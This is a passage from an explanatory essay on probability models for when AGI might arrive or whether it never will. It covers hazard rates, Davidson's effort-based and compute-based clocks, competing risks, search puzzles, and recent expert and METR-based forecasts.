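| Years | No event, constant hazard | No event, shrinking hazard | Survival curves averaged | Hazards averaged |
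|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 35% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 6% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 61% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Never | 0 | 61% | 30% | 0 |

The mistake is hard to notice at first because the two methods differ by less than one percentage point after ten years. Averaging the hazards with equal weights makes the combined survival probability the square root of the product of the two models' survival probabilities, so if either goes to zero, the combined probability does too. The same happens with unequal weights, so even a fixed 1% weight on a model in which the event is eventually certain would make it eventually certain in the combined forecast.

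A forecaster can still combine hazards correctly by updating the weights each year. After 50 years without the event, the constant-hazard model has a weight of only 12%, because such a long wait is unlikely under that model. The combined hazard is then 0.6% a year, compared with 2.5% under fixed weights.

Davidson compares the long-run behaviour of such mixtures to the result in economics that someone who is unsure which constant discount rate is right should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate they consider possible. The present value of a payment shrinks with its delay much as a survival probability shrinks with time, and when several such curves are averaged, the one that falls most slowly eventually makes up nearly all of the average. In a mixture of forecasts, a model that leaves some chance that the event never happens has a survival curve that levels off above zero.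 That model, however small its initial weight, therefore eventually outweighs every model in which the event is certain to happen.

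## When the attempt fades or is cut off

A forecaster can be sure that AGI is possible and still think that it may never arrive. Researchers could lose interest, investors could stop paying, or a war could destroy the laboratories. The true yearly chance of AGI arriving would then fall, and it could easily fall fast enough to leave a large chance that AGI never arrives.

### Counting effort instead of years

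Suppose that success depends on effort, so that a year without research adds nothing to the chance of AGI. Let E(t) be the total effort up to time t, and let r(e) be the hazard per unit of effort once the total has reached e. The hazard per year is then r(E(t)) multiplied by the effort per year, which is the slope of E. If M is all the effort that people will ever make, changing the variable from time to effort gives

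H(∞) = ∫₀^∞ r(E(t)) × E′(t) dt = ∫₀^M r(e) de.

The last expression contains no dates, so the probability that the event never occurs is the survival function, written in terms of effort instead of years and evaluated at the total effort M. That probability is the same whether people spread the effort over ten years or ten thousand. If M is infinite, the usual test applies to r. If M is finite, the event has some chance of never occurring even when r is constant.

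For example, suppose the hazard is 3% in the first year and effort then shrinks by 10% a year. Total effort adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten years of work at the first year's pace. The total hazard is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, and the probability that the event never occurs is exp(−0.3), or about 74%.

The result depends heavily on what happens before and after the decline. If effort first grows by 50% a year for five years and then shrinks by 10% a year, the total is about 89 years of work at the first year's pace, and the probability that AGI never arrives drops to 7%. If the decline stops at 1% of the initial effort because a few enthusiasts carry on forever, AGI is certain to arrive, but the average wait would be thousands of years.

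The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who learns from failure. Suppose the forecaster starts with a semi-informative prior that has a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, 70 years of AGI research have failed, and only 50 more will ever take place. The chance of success in those 50 years is 50/(299 + 70 + 50), or 12%. That leaves an 88% chance that AGI never arrives, even though the forecaster gives no probability to its being impossible.

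| First-trial probability | Never, if work stops after 50 more years | After 500 more years | After 5,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 59% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1/100 | 77% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 88% | 42% | 6.9% |
| 1/1000 | 96% | 68% | 18% |

A forecaster who doesn't know when the work will stop can average over the possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that research ends after 50 years and a 90% chance that it goes on forever, then under the 1/300 prior the probability that the event never occurs is 10% × 88%, or about 9%.

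### Davidson's researcher and compute clocks

Besides calendar years, Davidson uses two trial clocks that depend on effort. On the researcher clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. On the compute clock, it is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He counts percentage increases because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

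He derives the researcher clock from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

A′ = δ × L × A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, A′ is its rate of increase, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If φ is positive, past progress makes researchers more productive. If φ is negative, it makes them less productive, perhaps because they have already found the easy ideas. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because numbers of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Dividing by A^φ and integrating gives

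A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × R,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. So A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), and every 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage. If each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in R.

In this model, the event can be certain to happen eventually even if ideas keep getting harder to find. With φ = −3, for example, the technology improves only as the fourth root of the total work done, but it improves without limit if the work continues. There is a chance that the event never happens only if either the technology or the total work has a ceiling.

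If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, R eventually does too, and every year then contains the same number of trials. If the number of researchers stays constant, each 1% increase in R takes longer than the one before, so the number of trials per year falls as 1/t and the total number grows as ln t. With one virtual success, the probability of no AGI eventually falls as 1/ln t, which corresponds to a hazard of about 1/(t ln t). As shown earlier, the event is certain to happen eventually under such a hazard, but the probability that it has happened approaches 1 extremely slowly.

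Davidson works out a case in which the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. Viewed from the start, the probability of no AGI is 67% after 150 years of effort, 52% after 5,000 years and 41% after 1.2 million years. On the calendar clock, with the same prior, it would be 6% after 5,000 years. Davidson's calculation, if extended, implies that the probability would take more than 10⁴⁷ years to fall to 10%. He presents these long tails as an advantage for anyone who thinks the calendar clock leaves too little probability for very late dates.

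The next table applies the researcher clock from 2026 onwards, using Davidson's central settings. In these settings, the yearly chance would start at 1/300 if the field grew by 4.3% a year (the average for American research), but the field has actually grown by 11% a year.

| Number of AI researchers after 2026 | AGI within 50 years | AGI within 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 11% a year | 21% | 84% | 0 |
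| Stays constant | 8% | 19% | 0 |
| Shrinks by 10% a year | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Drops to zero | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first row can't last for long with human researchers because, as Davidson points out, most of the population would soon be working on AI. In the third row, all future work combined roughly doubles the total so far. After so many doublings without success, one more adds little to the chance of it.

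Davidson also considers counting each researcher-year as one trial, but rejects it. If the field kept growing exponentially, a forecaster using this clock would be as hopeful about the next year after a million years of failure as after a thousand. If the number of researchers stayed constant, this clock would behave like the calendar clock. The choice between the researcher-year clock and the percentage clock changes the forecast dates enormously, but under both, AGI is certain if researchers' total work is unlimited and may never arrive if it is finite.

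The compute clock advances only when developers set a new record for the largest training run, so it can stop while research continues. If the records end, there are no more trials, even if developers keep training thousands of systems of the same size. Any permanent ceiling on the largest run therefore leaves some chance that the event never happens.

Davidson's central version of this clock starts with one dollar's worth of computation in 1956 and counts five doublings of computation as one doubling of researcher-years. The largest run by 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. On Davidson's settings, and given that AGI has not arrived so far, the next tenfold increase has about a 2% chance of producing it. If the largest run grows another thousandfold and growth then stops, the probability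 that AGI never arrives is 94%, falling to 89% if growth stops after another millionfold increase. These figures, like all of Davidson's, do not account for how capable AI systems have become.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

The supply of computing power for AI is growing more slowly than in 2023, but still very fast. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. In November it estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold.

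The compute clock depends on the largest training run, which has grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is roughly 160 successive increases of 1% each year, compared with 92 if growth were 2.5 times a year. The largest run can outgrow the world's supply of chips only by using a rising share of them or running for longer, and both have limits.

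Money is another constraint. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Five more years at that pace would raise it from about $40 billion a year to $41 trillion, roughly a third of the world's present output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations within months. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

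Growth could still continue until 2030. Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks in computing power, electricity and data in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them up to that year. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also think that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach to AI will reach its natural limits by then.

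Genewein and colleagues split the growth into three parts. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, investment has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. If annual investment stays constant, the largest run can still grow by a factor of 1.5 a year as hardware improves, which gives about 41 trials a year on the compute clock. Better algorithms add no trials, because Davidson's clock counts only raw computation. A forecaster who thinks algorithms matter as much as hardware would need a clock that counts both, and that clock would keep adding trials as algorithms improved, even after the largest run had stopped growing.

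A thousandfold increase takes about four years at a growth rate of five times a year, seven and a half years at 2.5 times, and 17 years at 1.5 times. The growth rate strongly affects when AGI might arrive, and some forecasts of early AGI rely on it. But if records stop after the same thousandfold increase at any of these rates, the rate doesn't affect the probability that AGI never arrives. That probability depends on whether growth ever ends for good and how much growth happens first, which studies of the years to 2030 can't settle.

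Present growth may also be a poor guide because the hazard in any future year assumes that AGI has not arrived by then, so it depends on how much people would still invest after all those failures. Davidson considers a $100 billion training run plausible only if earlier investments bring promising and profitable results. If disappointed investors leave, effort will fall fastest in the futures where AGI has failed to appear, and the probability that it never arrives depends on those futures.

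### When another event comes first

Human extinction would immediately end the attempt to build AGI, and so would a worldwide ban that nobody ever lifted. Suppose that, while the attempt lasts, AGI has a constant yearly hazard of 3%, and an event that permanently rules it out has a constant yearly hazard of 0.5%. AGI is then six times as likely as the other event to come first, so it arrives with probability 6/7 and never arrives with probability 1/7, or about 14%.

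This is consistent with the test, even though a constant 3% adds up to infinity. The 3% is the chance of AGI given that it has neither happened nor become impossible. The test uses the chance of AGI given only that it has not happened, a condition that includes futures where it has become impossible. Statisticians call the first a cause-specific hazard and the second a subdistribution hazard.

The hazard for the test follows from the survival function. The chance that neither event has happened by year t is exp(−0.035t), so the probability of no AGI is

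S(t) = 1/7 + (6/7) × exp(−0.035t).

New arrivals of AGI occur at the rate 0.03 × exp(−0.035t). Dividing by S(t), and multiplying top and bottom by 7, gives the hazard:

h(t) = 0.21 × exp(−0.035t) / (1 + 6 × exp(−0.035t)).

The top of this fraction is minus the slope of the bottom, so the integral is the fall in the logarithm of the bottom, from ln 7 at the start to ln 1 in the limit:

∫₀^∞ h(t) dt = ln 7 ≈ 1.95.

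This is finite, and exp(−ln 7) is 1/7, as it should be.

| Years from now | AGI has arrived | AGI ruled out | Still undecided | Hazard while undecided | Hazard given only no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 50 | 71% | 12% | 17% | 3% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.02% |

The probability of never also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since learned only the inputs to AI research and that AGI has not arrived. In the example, an isolated forecaster who knew only that AGI had not arrived would raise the probability of never from 14% to 49% after 50 years, because the other event, human extinction or a permanent ban, might have happened unnoticed. A forecaster who could see that neither had happened would leave it at 14%,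 however many years had passed. The earlier rule that failure raises a positive probability of never applies when the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened.

It may be hard to tell whether a ban is permanent. If every ban has at least a 1% chance of ending each year, and research then resumes at a 3% hazard, bans only delay AGI and the probability that it never arrives is zero. So the 0.5% should include only the chance of a ban that lasts forever.

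Even a small risk that AGI is permanently prevented leaves some chance that it never arrives, and that chance is larger if AGI is slow to arrive. For example, if the first-trial probability is 1/300 and there have been 70 failures, a 0.5% yearly hazard of permanent prevention gives a 71% probability that AGI never arrives.

Natural disasters alone set a small minimum for this probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the yearly chance of natural causes driving humanity extinct is below 1 in 870,000. If it were 1 in 870,000, the probability that extinction came before AGI would be about 1 in 26,000 with a constant 3% hazard of AGI, and 0.3% with the 1/300 prior on the calendar clock. On the researcher clock with a constant number of researchers, it would be about 65%, even though AGI would be certain to arrive eventually without extinction.

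### A finite total hazard as a condition for survival

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the test to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. By that test, lasting survival requires a finite cumulative risk. They exclude natural disasters, so "survival" means that humanity never destroys itself.

Besides the model of safety spending described earlier, they give a simpler one in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. They use the same change of variable as for effort:

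∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A)/A′ dA,

where δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and A′ is how fast technology is advancing when it reaches that level. Faster progress through a dangerous stage means fewer years spent in it. A temporary acceleration therefore lowers the cumulative risk if it is finite, even if the hazard rises at first. If the cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration can't help, but a permanent one might make it finite.

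Stopping makes eventual catastrophe certain in this model, because the hazard then stays at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again, and repeating that century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

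The conclusion changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and give the example of building an AI whose immediate effects nobody knows. If each step carries a fixed risk, however fast people take it, the cumulative risk depends only on which steps they take. If they stop, the cumulative risk stays finite, just as the cumulative hazard of AGI does when research stops.

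Even when the danger comes from having the technology, acceleration is safe only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In a counterexample, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the hazard by (1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total over all time is finite only if k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and civilisation survives with probability exp(−2), or 14%. If technology speeds up so that k = 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the yearly hazard still falls towards zero.

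## When failure does not lower the yearly chance

In most of the models so far, the yearly chance of AGI falls, either because each failure makes the task look harder or because people stop trying. In some searches the chance rises instead, because each failure rules out one place to look and makes the remaining places more likely to hold the answer. If AI research is a search of this kind, seventy years of failure could be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

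### A letter in a desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The ups and downs of the hope function in a fruitless search*, studied a puzzle of this sort. A letter has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, all equally likely, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the next drawer, and how likely is it that the letter is in the desk at all?

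Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* credits Falk with a short solution. Imagine two extra drawers, both locked, which hold the letter whenever it isn't in the desk. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After n empty ones, 10 − n remain, of which 8 − n are in the desk, so

chance for the next drawer = 1/(10 − n),

chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − n)/(10 − n).

After seven empty drawers, the chance that the next drawer holds the item has risen from 10% to 33%, while the chance that any unopened drawer holds it has fallen from 80% to 33%. The two chances are equal because only one drawer is left.

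*belief revision as probability elimination*, an online explanation of Bayes' rule, sets the same puzzle with socks that have an 80% chance of being in a dresser. Each empty drawer is evidence against the whole dresser, so after six of them the chance that the socks are elsewhere has risen from 20% to 50%, and the next drawer has a 25% chance. One reader objects in the comments that the whole 80% should end up on the last drawer, which would be right if the search could not change the 80%.

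The chance of opening all eight drawers without success is

(9/10)(8/9)(7/8) … (2/3) = 2/10,

which is the original 20%. So the hazard rises at every step and still leaves a chance of never, because the search then ends and the total stays finite. With a thousand drawers and one opened each year, the hazard would rise for a thousand years, from 0.08% to 0.40%, and then drop to zero. (A hazard that rose forever would make the event certain.)

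The rise depends on remembering which drawers are empty. Suppose a forgetful searcher opens one of the eight at random each time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the formula for this case, in a model of a software agent that looks through old records for a missing specification. If the item is there with probability p, and each search of the right place finds it with probability α, the chance of success after k failures is

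p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k).

For the forgetful searcher, p is 0.8 and α is 1/8.

| Failed attempts | Next drawer, careful searcher | Letter in desk, careful searcher | Next drawer, forgetful searcher | Letter in desk, forgetful searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% | 8.8% | 70% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 7.6% | 61% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 7.2% | 58% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.7% | 22% |

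Both searchers start with the same beliefs and have a 20% chance of never finding the letter, but one's hazard rate rises until the search is over while the other's falls from the start. You therefore can't infer much about the chance that an event never happens from whether its hazard rate is rising or falling, unless you also know how the rate continues.

### Computing power as a row of drawers

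AI research resembles the careful search in at least one respect. If developers train a system with a given amount of computation and it isn't AGI, they don't need to try the same thing again.

Davidson considers a model along these lines, in which the amount of computation that AGI requires has a log-uniform distribution, so every factor of ten within the range is equally likely. Each of the twenty factors gets 4%, and the remaining 20% covers the possibility that AGI requires more computation than the top of the range. This is equivalent to searching a desk with twenty drawers. The first tenfold increase has a 4% chance of producing AGI. After ten failures, the next has a chance of 4/60, or 6.7%, and after nineteen, the last has a chance of 4/24, or 17%.

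In Davidson's usual compute-based model, by contrast, each increase in computation that fails to produce AGI lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. The models disagree because the log-uniform one sets an upper limit on how much computation AGI could require, so each failure leaves fewer possibilities below that limit. The usual model has no such limit, so failure mainly suggests that AGI requires far more computation than anyone has tried.

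The rise in the chance is only as credible as the upper limit of the range. If a forecaster spreads the same 80% over forty factors of ten instead of twenty, the chance of success at the next factor after ten failures is 2.5% instead of 6.7%. The remaining 20% covers both the possibility that AGI never arrives and the possibility that it needs more computation than the range allows for, and the model doesn't separate the two.

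The chance per year can fall even while the chance per factor of ten rises, if growth slows. When the chance per factor of ten is 6.7%, the yearly chance is 4.7% if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, but only 1.2% if it grows by 50% a year. If growth stops for good, the remaining factors of ten are never reached.

### Several goals instead of one

A hazard can also rise because AGI requires achieving several goals, and nobody can achieve them all at once. Davidson models this by giving each goal its own semi-informative prior. Researchers work on all the goals at the same time in his conjunctive model, while in his sequential model they can start each goal only after finishing the previous one.

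Take two goals pursued side by side, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. The chance of completing one of them within n years is n/(99 + n), so the chance of completing both is

(n/(99 + n))².

The yearly chance of AGI starts at one in 10,000, because both goals would have to be achieved in the first year. It rises to 0.16% after ten years and peaks at 0.35% after about 70. It then falls to 0.15% after 500 years, since by then at least one goal has probably proved difficult and the forecaster has lowered their estimate for it. The chance eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, so AGI is still certain to arrive eventually. Sequential goals give a similar curve, except that the chance in the first year is zero.

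If AGI requires achieving several goals, each goal that might be impossible raises the chance that AGI never arrives. Suppose there are two such goals, each with an independent 10% chance of never being achieved. AGI then arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves a 19% chance that it never does. By contrast, when any one of several causes could produce an event, each additional cause lowers the chance that the event never occurs.

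Such models hardly change Davidson's forecast for 2036, because they make no assumption about how many goals researchers have already reached. In the two-goal example, the 0.35% chance after 70 years averages over two situations. If researchers have reached one goal, the chance for the next year is 1/170, or 0.59%. If they have reached neither, it is 1/170 squared, which is 170 times lower. Someone could tell these situations apart by looking at the research, but not from knowing only that AGI hasn't arrived.

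### Forecasts from measured progress

After 70 failures, models based on failure alone put the chance of AGI in the next year at 0.3% to 1.4%. Many people who follow the research now give estimates tens or hundreds of times higher.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to Davidson's AGI. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. Both forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

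Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than Davidson's. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

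The AI Futures Project's largest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

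A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

- Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast.
- Better methods require both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
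- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The yearly chance of AGI would then rise steeply. The third step could also reverse this rise, because as ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. If it stops growing, progress slows again.

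Lifland and colleagues get a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 when they extrapolate the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and mid-2028 when they extrapolate employees' own reports of their speed-up. Their full model, restricted to the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if improvements in software alone can sustain runaway progress. Davidson is also associated with very low failure-only estimates, but those use different evidence from this forecast, which is one of the fastest.

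The agreement among these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several rely on data from the same company. METR's estimate of a factor of two could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as METR's by November 2026, so the February median comes from a small and unusual part of the model's predictions.

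Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Professional-level forecasters with strong records in geopolitics were the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years for AGI were off by the same proportion, AGI would arrive in two to nine years.

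### Broad forecasts and their hazards

Experts still disagree widely, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that a forecast should therefore cover most of the range. He forecasts when we will have "transformative AI", which would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and fast enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred years.

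Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a distribution of the same general shape for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports a 10% chance within a year, a median four years away and a 10% chance beyond 25 years. These percentiles are enough to calculate the average chance per year in each period, given no arrival before it:

| Forecast | Period | Average chance per year |
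|---|---|---|
| Ord | First 3 years | 3.5% |
| Ord | Next 9 years | 6.3% |
| Ord | Next 88 years | 1.8% |
| Kokotajlo | First year | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | Next 3 years | 18% |
| Kokotajlo | Next 21 years | 7% |

Both hazards rise and then fall. A forecaster who thinks current methods may succeed within a decade expects the yearly chance to rise as those methods mature. If the methods reach their limits without producing AGI, the forecaster will conclude that something is missing, and the chance will fall. Neither set of percentiles is enough to determine whether AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because that depends on how much of the last 10% is the probability that it never does.

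Measurements can also move these forecasts in either direction. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of a company's coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added coding speed-ups and revenue as ways to predict that milestone, but shortened the forecasts only slightly. METR's report then moved them much further. Meanwhile, a few more months passed without AGI, which by the rule of succession should have lowered the chance very slightly.

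### How much the measurements have to prove

Davidson's models deliberately exclude this evidence because his isolated forecaster never sees the systems. Davidson accepts that someone who can measure how much progress is still needed might justify a much lower forecast than his, and the same reasoning can justify a much higher one. A 0.3% chance based on failure alone is consistent with a 50% chance based on both failure and measurements.

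But the gap between them does show how strong the measurements must be. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance based on past failures alone is 0.27% for 2027 and 2.6% for the decade to 2036. Suppose progress in AI ruled out every date after 2036 but did not change the relative chances of the years from 2027 to 2036. The chance for 2027 would rise to 0.27/2.6, or about 10%. Starting from Laplace's rule would give about 11%.

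Present systems make it fairly easy to believe that AGI is no longer centuries away. But to get from 10% to the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, the evidence must also be about five to 16 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in the following nine years. That part of the case depends on the extrapolations, and on whether tasks with clear answers are a good guide to the rest of research. The case for leaving the failure-only range is much stronger than the case for any particular year.

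### If a near-term forecast fails

Suppose a forecaster adopts Legg's 65% for AGI before 2028, and divides the rest into 30% for later and 5% for never. The 30% and the 5% are illustrative and don't come from Legg. If 2028 begins without AGI, only the last two possibilities remain, and the probability of never becomes

5% / (30% + 5%) = 14%.

The chance of a later arrival rises from 30% to 86%, and the probability of never nearly triples.

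Forecasters learn more from a missed forecast when they were more confident in it. Someone with Ord's forecast puts the chance of AGI in the next year at only about 3.5%, so a year without AGI would raise a 5% probability that it never arrives to 5.2%. Under the rule of succession with a first-trial probability of 1/300, another 685 years of failure would have the same effect as one missed 65% forecast.

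A miss also reflects on the measurements. Suppose the forecaster's 65% came from two views. On the first, which has a weight of 75%, measured progress is a reliable guide, and AGI has an 85% chance of arriving before 2028 and is otherwise certain to come later. On the second, measured progress is a poor guide, the chance before 2028 is 5%, and the chance of never is 20%. Together they give exactly the 65%, 30% and 5% above. After a miss, the first view's weight falls from 75% to 32%:

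(0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.32.

If the chance of AGI in 2028 is then 50% under the first view and 5% under the second, the combined chance is 19%. The forecaster had expected the hazard to stay high, but one failure has cut it sharply, for the same reason that a button that has stayed silent becomes less likely to make a sound.

Lowering the yearly chance after a failed forecast assumes that everyone can agree it failed. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from below but has no sharp edge for the hikers who walk into it, and mentions an article in *Nature* that already counts current systems as AGI. Anyone who accepts that view does not need to estimate the probability that AGI never arrives. A missed forecast would also be weak evidence that AGI is hard to build if governments or companies had deliberately held development back, as Lifland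 and colleagues urge them to do. The forecaster should then consider the pause as the explanation before doubting the measurements, and the yearly chance could rise again when the pause ended.

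## Can a record of failure show that an event will never occur?

A record of failure cannot by itself show that an event will never occur, because it covers only the past, and whether the event is certain to occur eventually depends on its hazard over all future time. The record can still favour some models over others. Seventy years without AGI favour "never", but how strongly depends on the model that "never" is compared with.

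### Two futures with the same past

Suppose that for the first 200 years after 1956, two models both give AGI a hazard of 1/(300 + t) per year, where t is the number of years since 1956. This is a continuous version of Davidson's 1/300 prior. After that, the hazard keeps following the formula in the first model but halves every ten years in the second, perhaps because people lose interest.

At year 200 both hazards equal 1/500, and both models give a probability of 300/500, or 60%, that AGI has not arrived. From then on, the second hazard adds only

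(1/500) × 10/ln 2 ≈ 0.029

to the cumulative hazard. The second model therefore leaves a probability of 0.6 × exp(−0.029), or 58%, that AGI never arrives.

| Years since 1956 | No AGI, first model | No AGI, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 81% | 81% |
| 200 | 60% | 60% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 58% |
| Never | 0 | 58% |

For the first 200 years, the two models give the same probability to everything an observer could see, so the record does not change the odds between them. More cases would not help. If a thousand civilisations each tried to build AGI for 200 years, an observer could learn the first 200 years of the curve in great detail but nothing about the rest. With a longer record, an observer could tell these two models apart, but one could then construct another pair that differ only after that record ends.

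A forecaster may reasonably prefer simple curves to one that changes suddenly in year 200, but some simple curves make AGI certain eventually and others don't. The hazard 1/(300 + t) makes it certain, while 300/(300 + t)² leaves a 37% chance that it never arrives. The probability of 70 years of failure was 81% under the first and 83% under the second, so the record is only 1.02 times as likely under the second. Even a thousand years of failure would be only about twice as likely.

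### What seventy years of failure favour

The Bayes factor for two hypotheses is the probability of the observed record under one divided by its probability under the other. The evidence multiplies the odds between them by this factor. If AGI is impossible, 70 failures in 70 years had a probability of 1. Under Laplace's rule, they had a probability of 1/71, so they favour impossibility by a factor of 71. Under Davidson's 1/300 prior, the factor is only 1.23, by the formula 1 + n/b given earlier.

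| Alternative to "AGI is impossible" | Probability it gave to 70 failures | Odds by which the failures favour impossibility |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 71 to 1 |
| Constant 5% a year | 2.8% | 36 to 1 |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 59% | 1.7 to 1 |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 81% | 1.23 to 1 |
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 93% | 1.07 to 1 |
| AGI takes at least 100 years | 100% | 1 to 1 |

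The last row matters most for the argument because it shows that failure counts only against hypotheses that gave success a real chance by now. Someone who was sure in 1956 that AGI would come, but not for at least a century, predicted the record of failure as well as someone who thought it impossible.

A forecaster who started with 10% on AGI being impossible and 90% on Laplace's rule would now put 89% on impossibility. If the 90% had been on the 1/300 prior instead, the figure would be 12%, and if it had been on "at least 100 years", it would still be 10%. How strongly seventy years of failure suggest that AGI is impossible therefore depends on what people should have expected in 1956. Laplace's rule gives even odds of success in the first year, which was never a sensible expectation. Within Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, the evidence for impossibility is weak. With the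 1/300 prior, it would take about 2,700 years of failure for the evidence to favour impossibility by ten to one.

This is somewhat circular, because Davidson chose his range after 64 of those failures, and he avoided higher values partly because they would have moved him so far towards believing the goal was impossible. His main reasons, however, come from how long other goals have taken.

### A falling estimate and a falling chance

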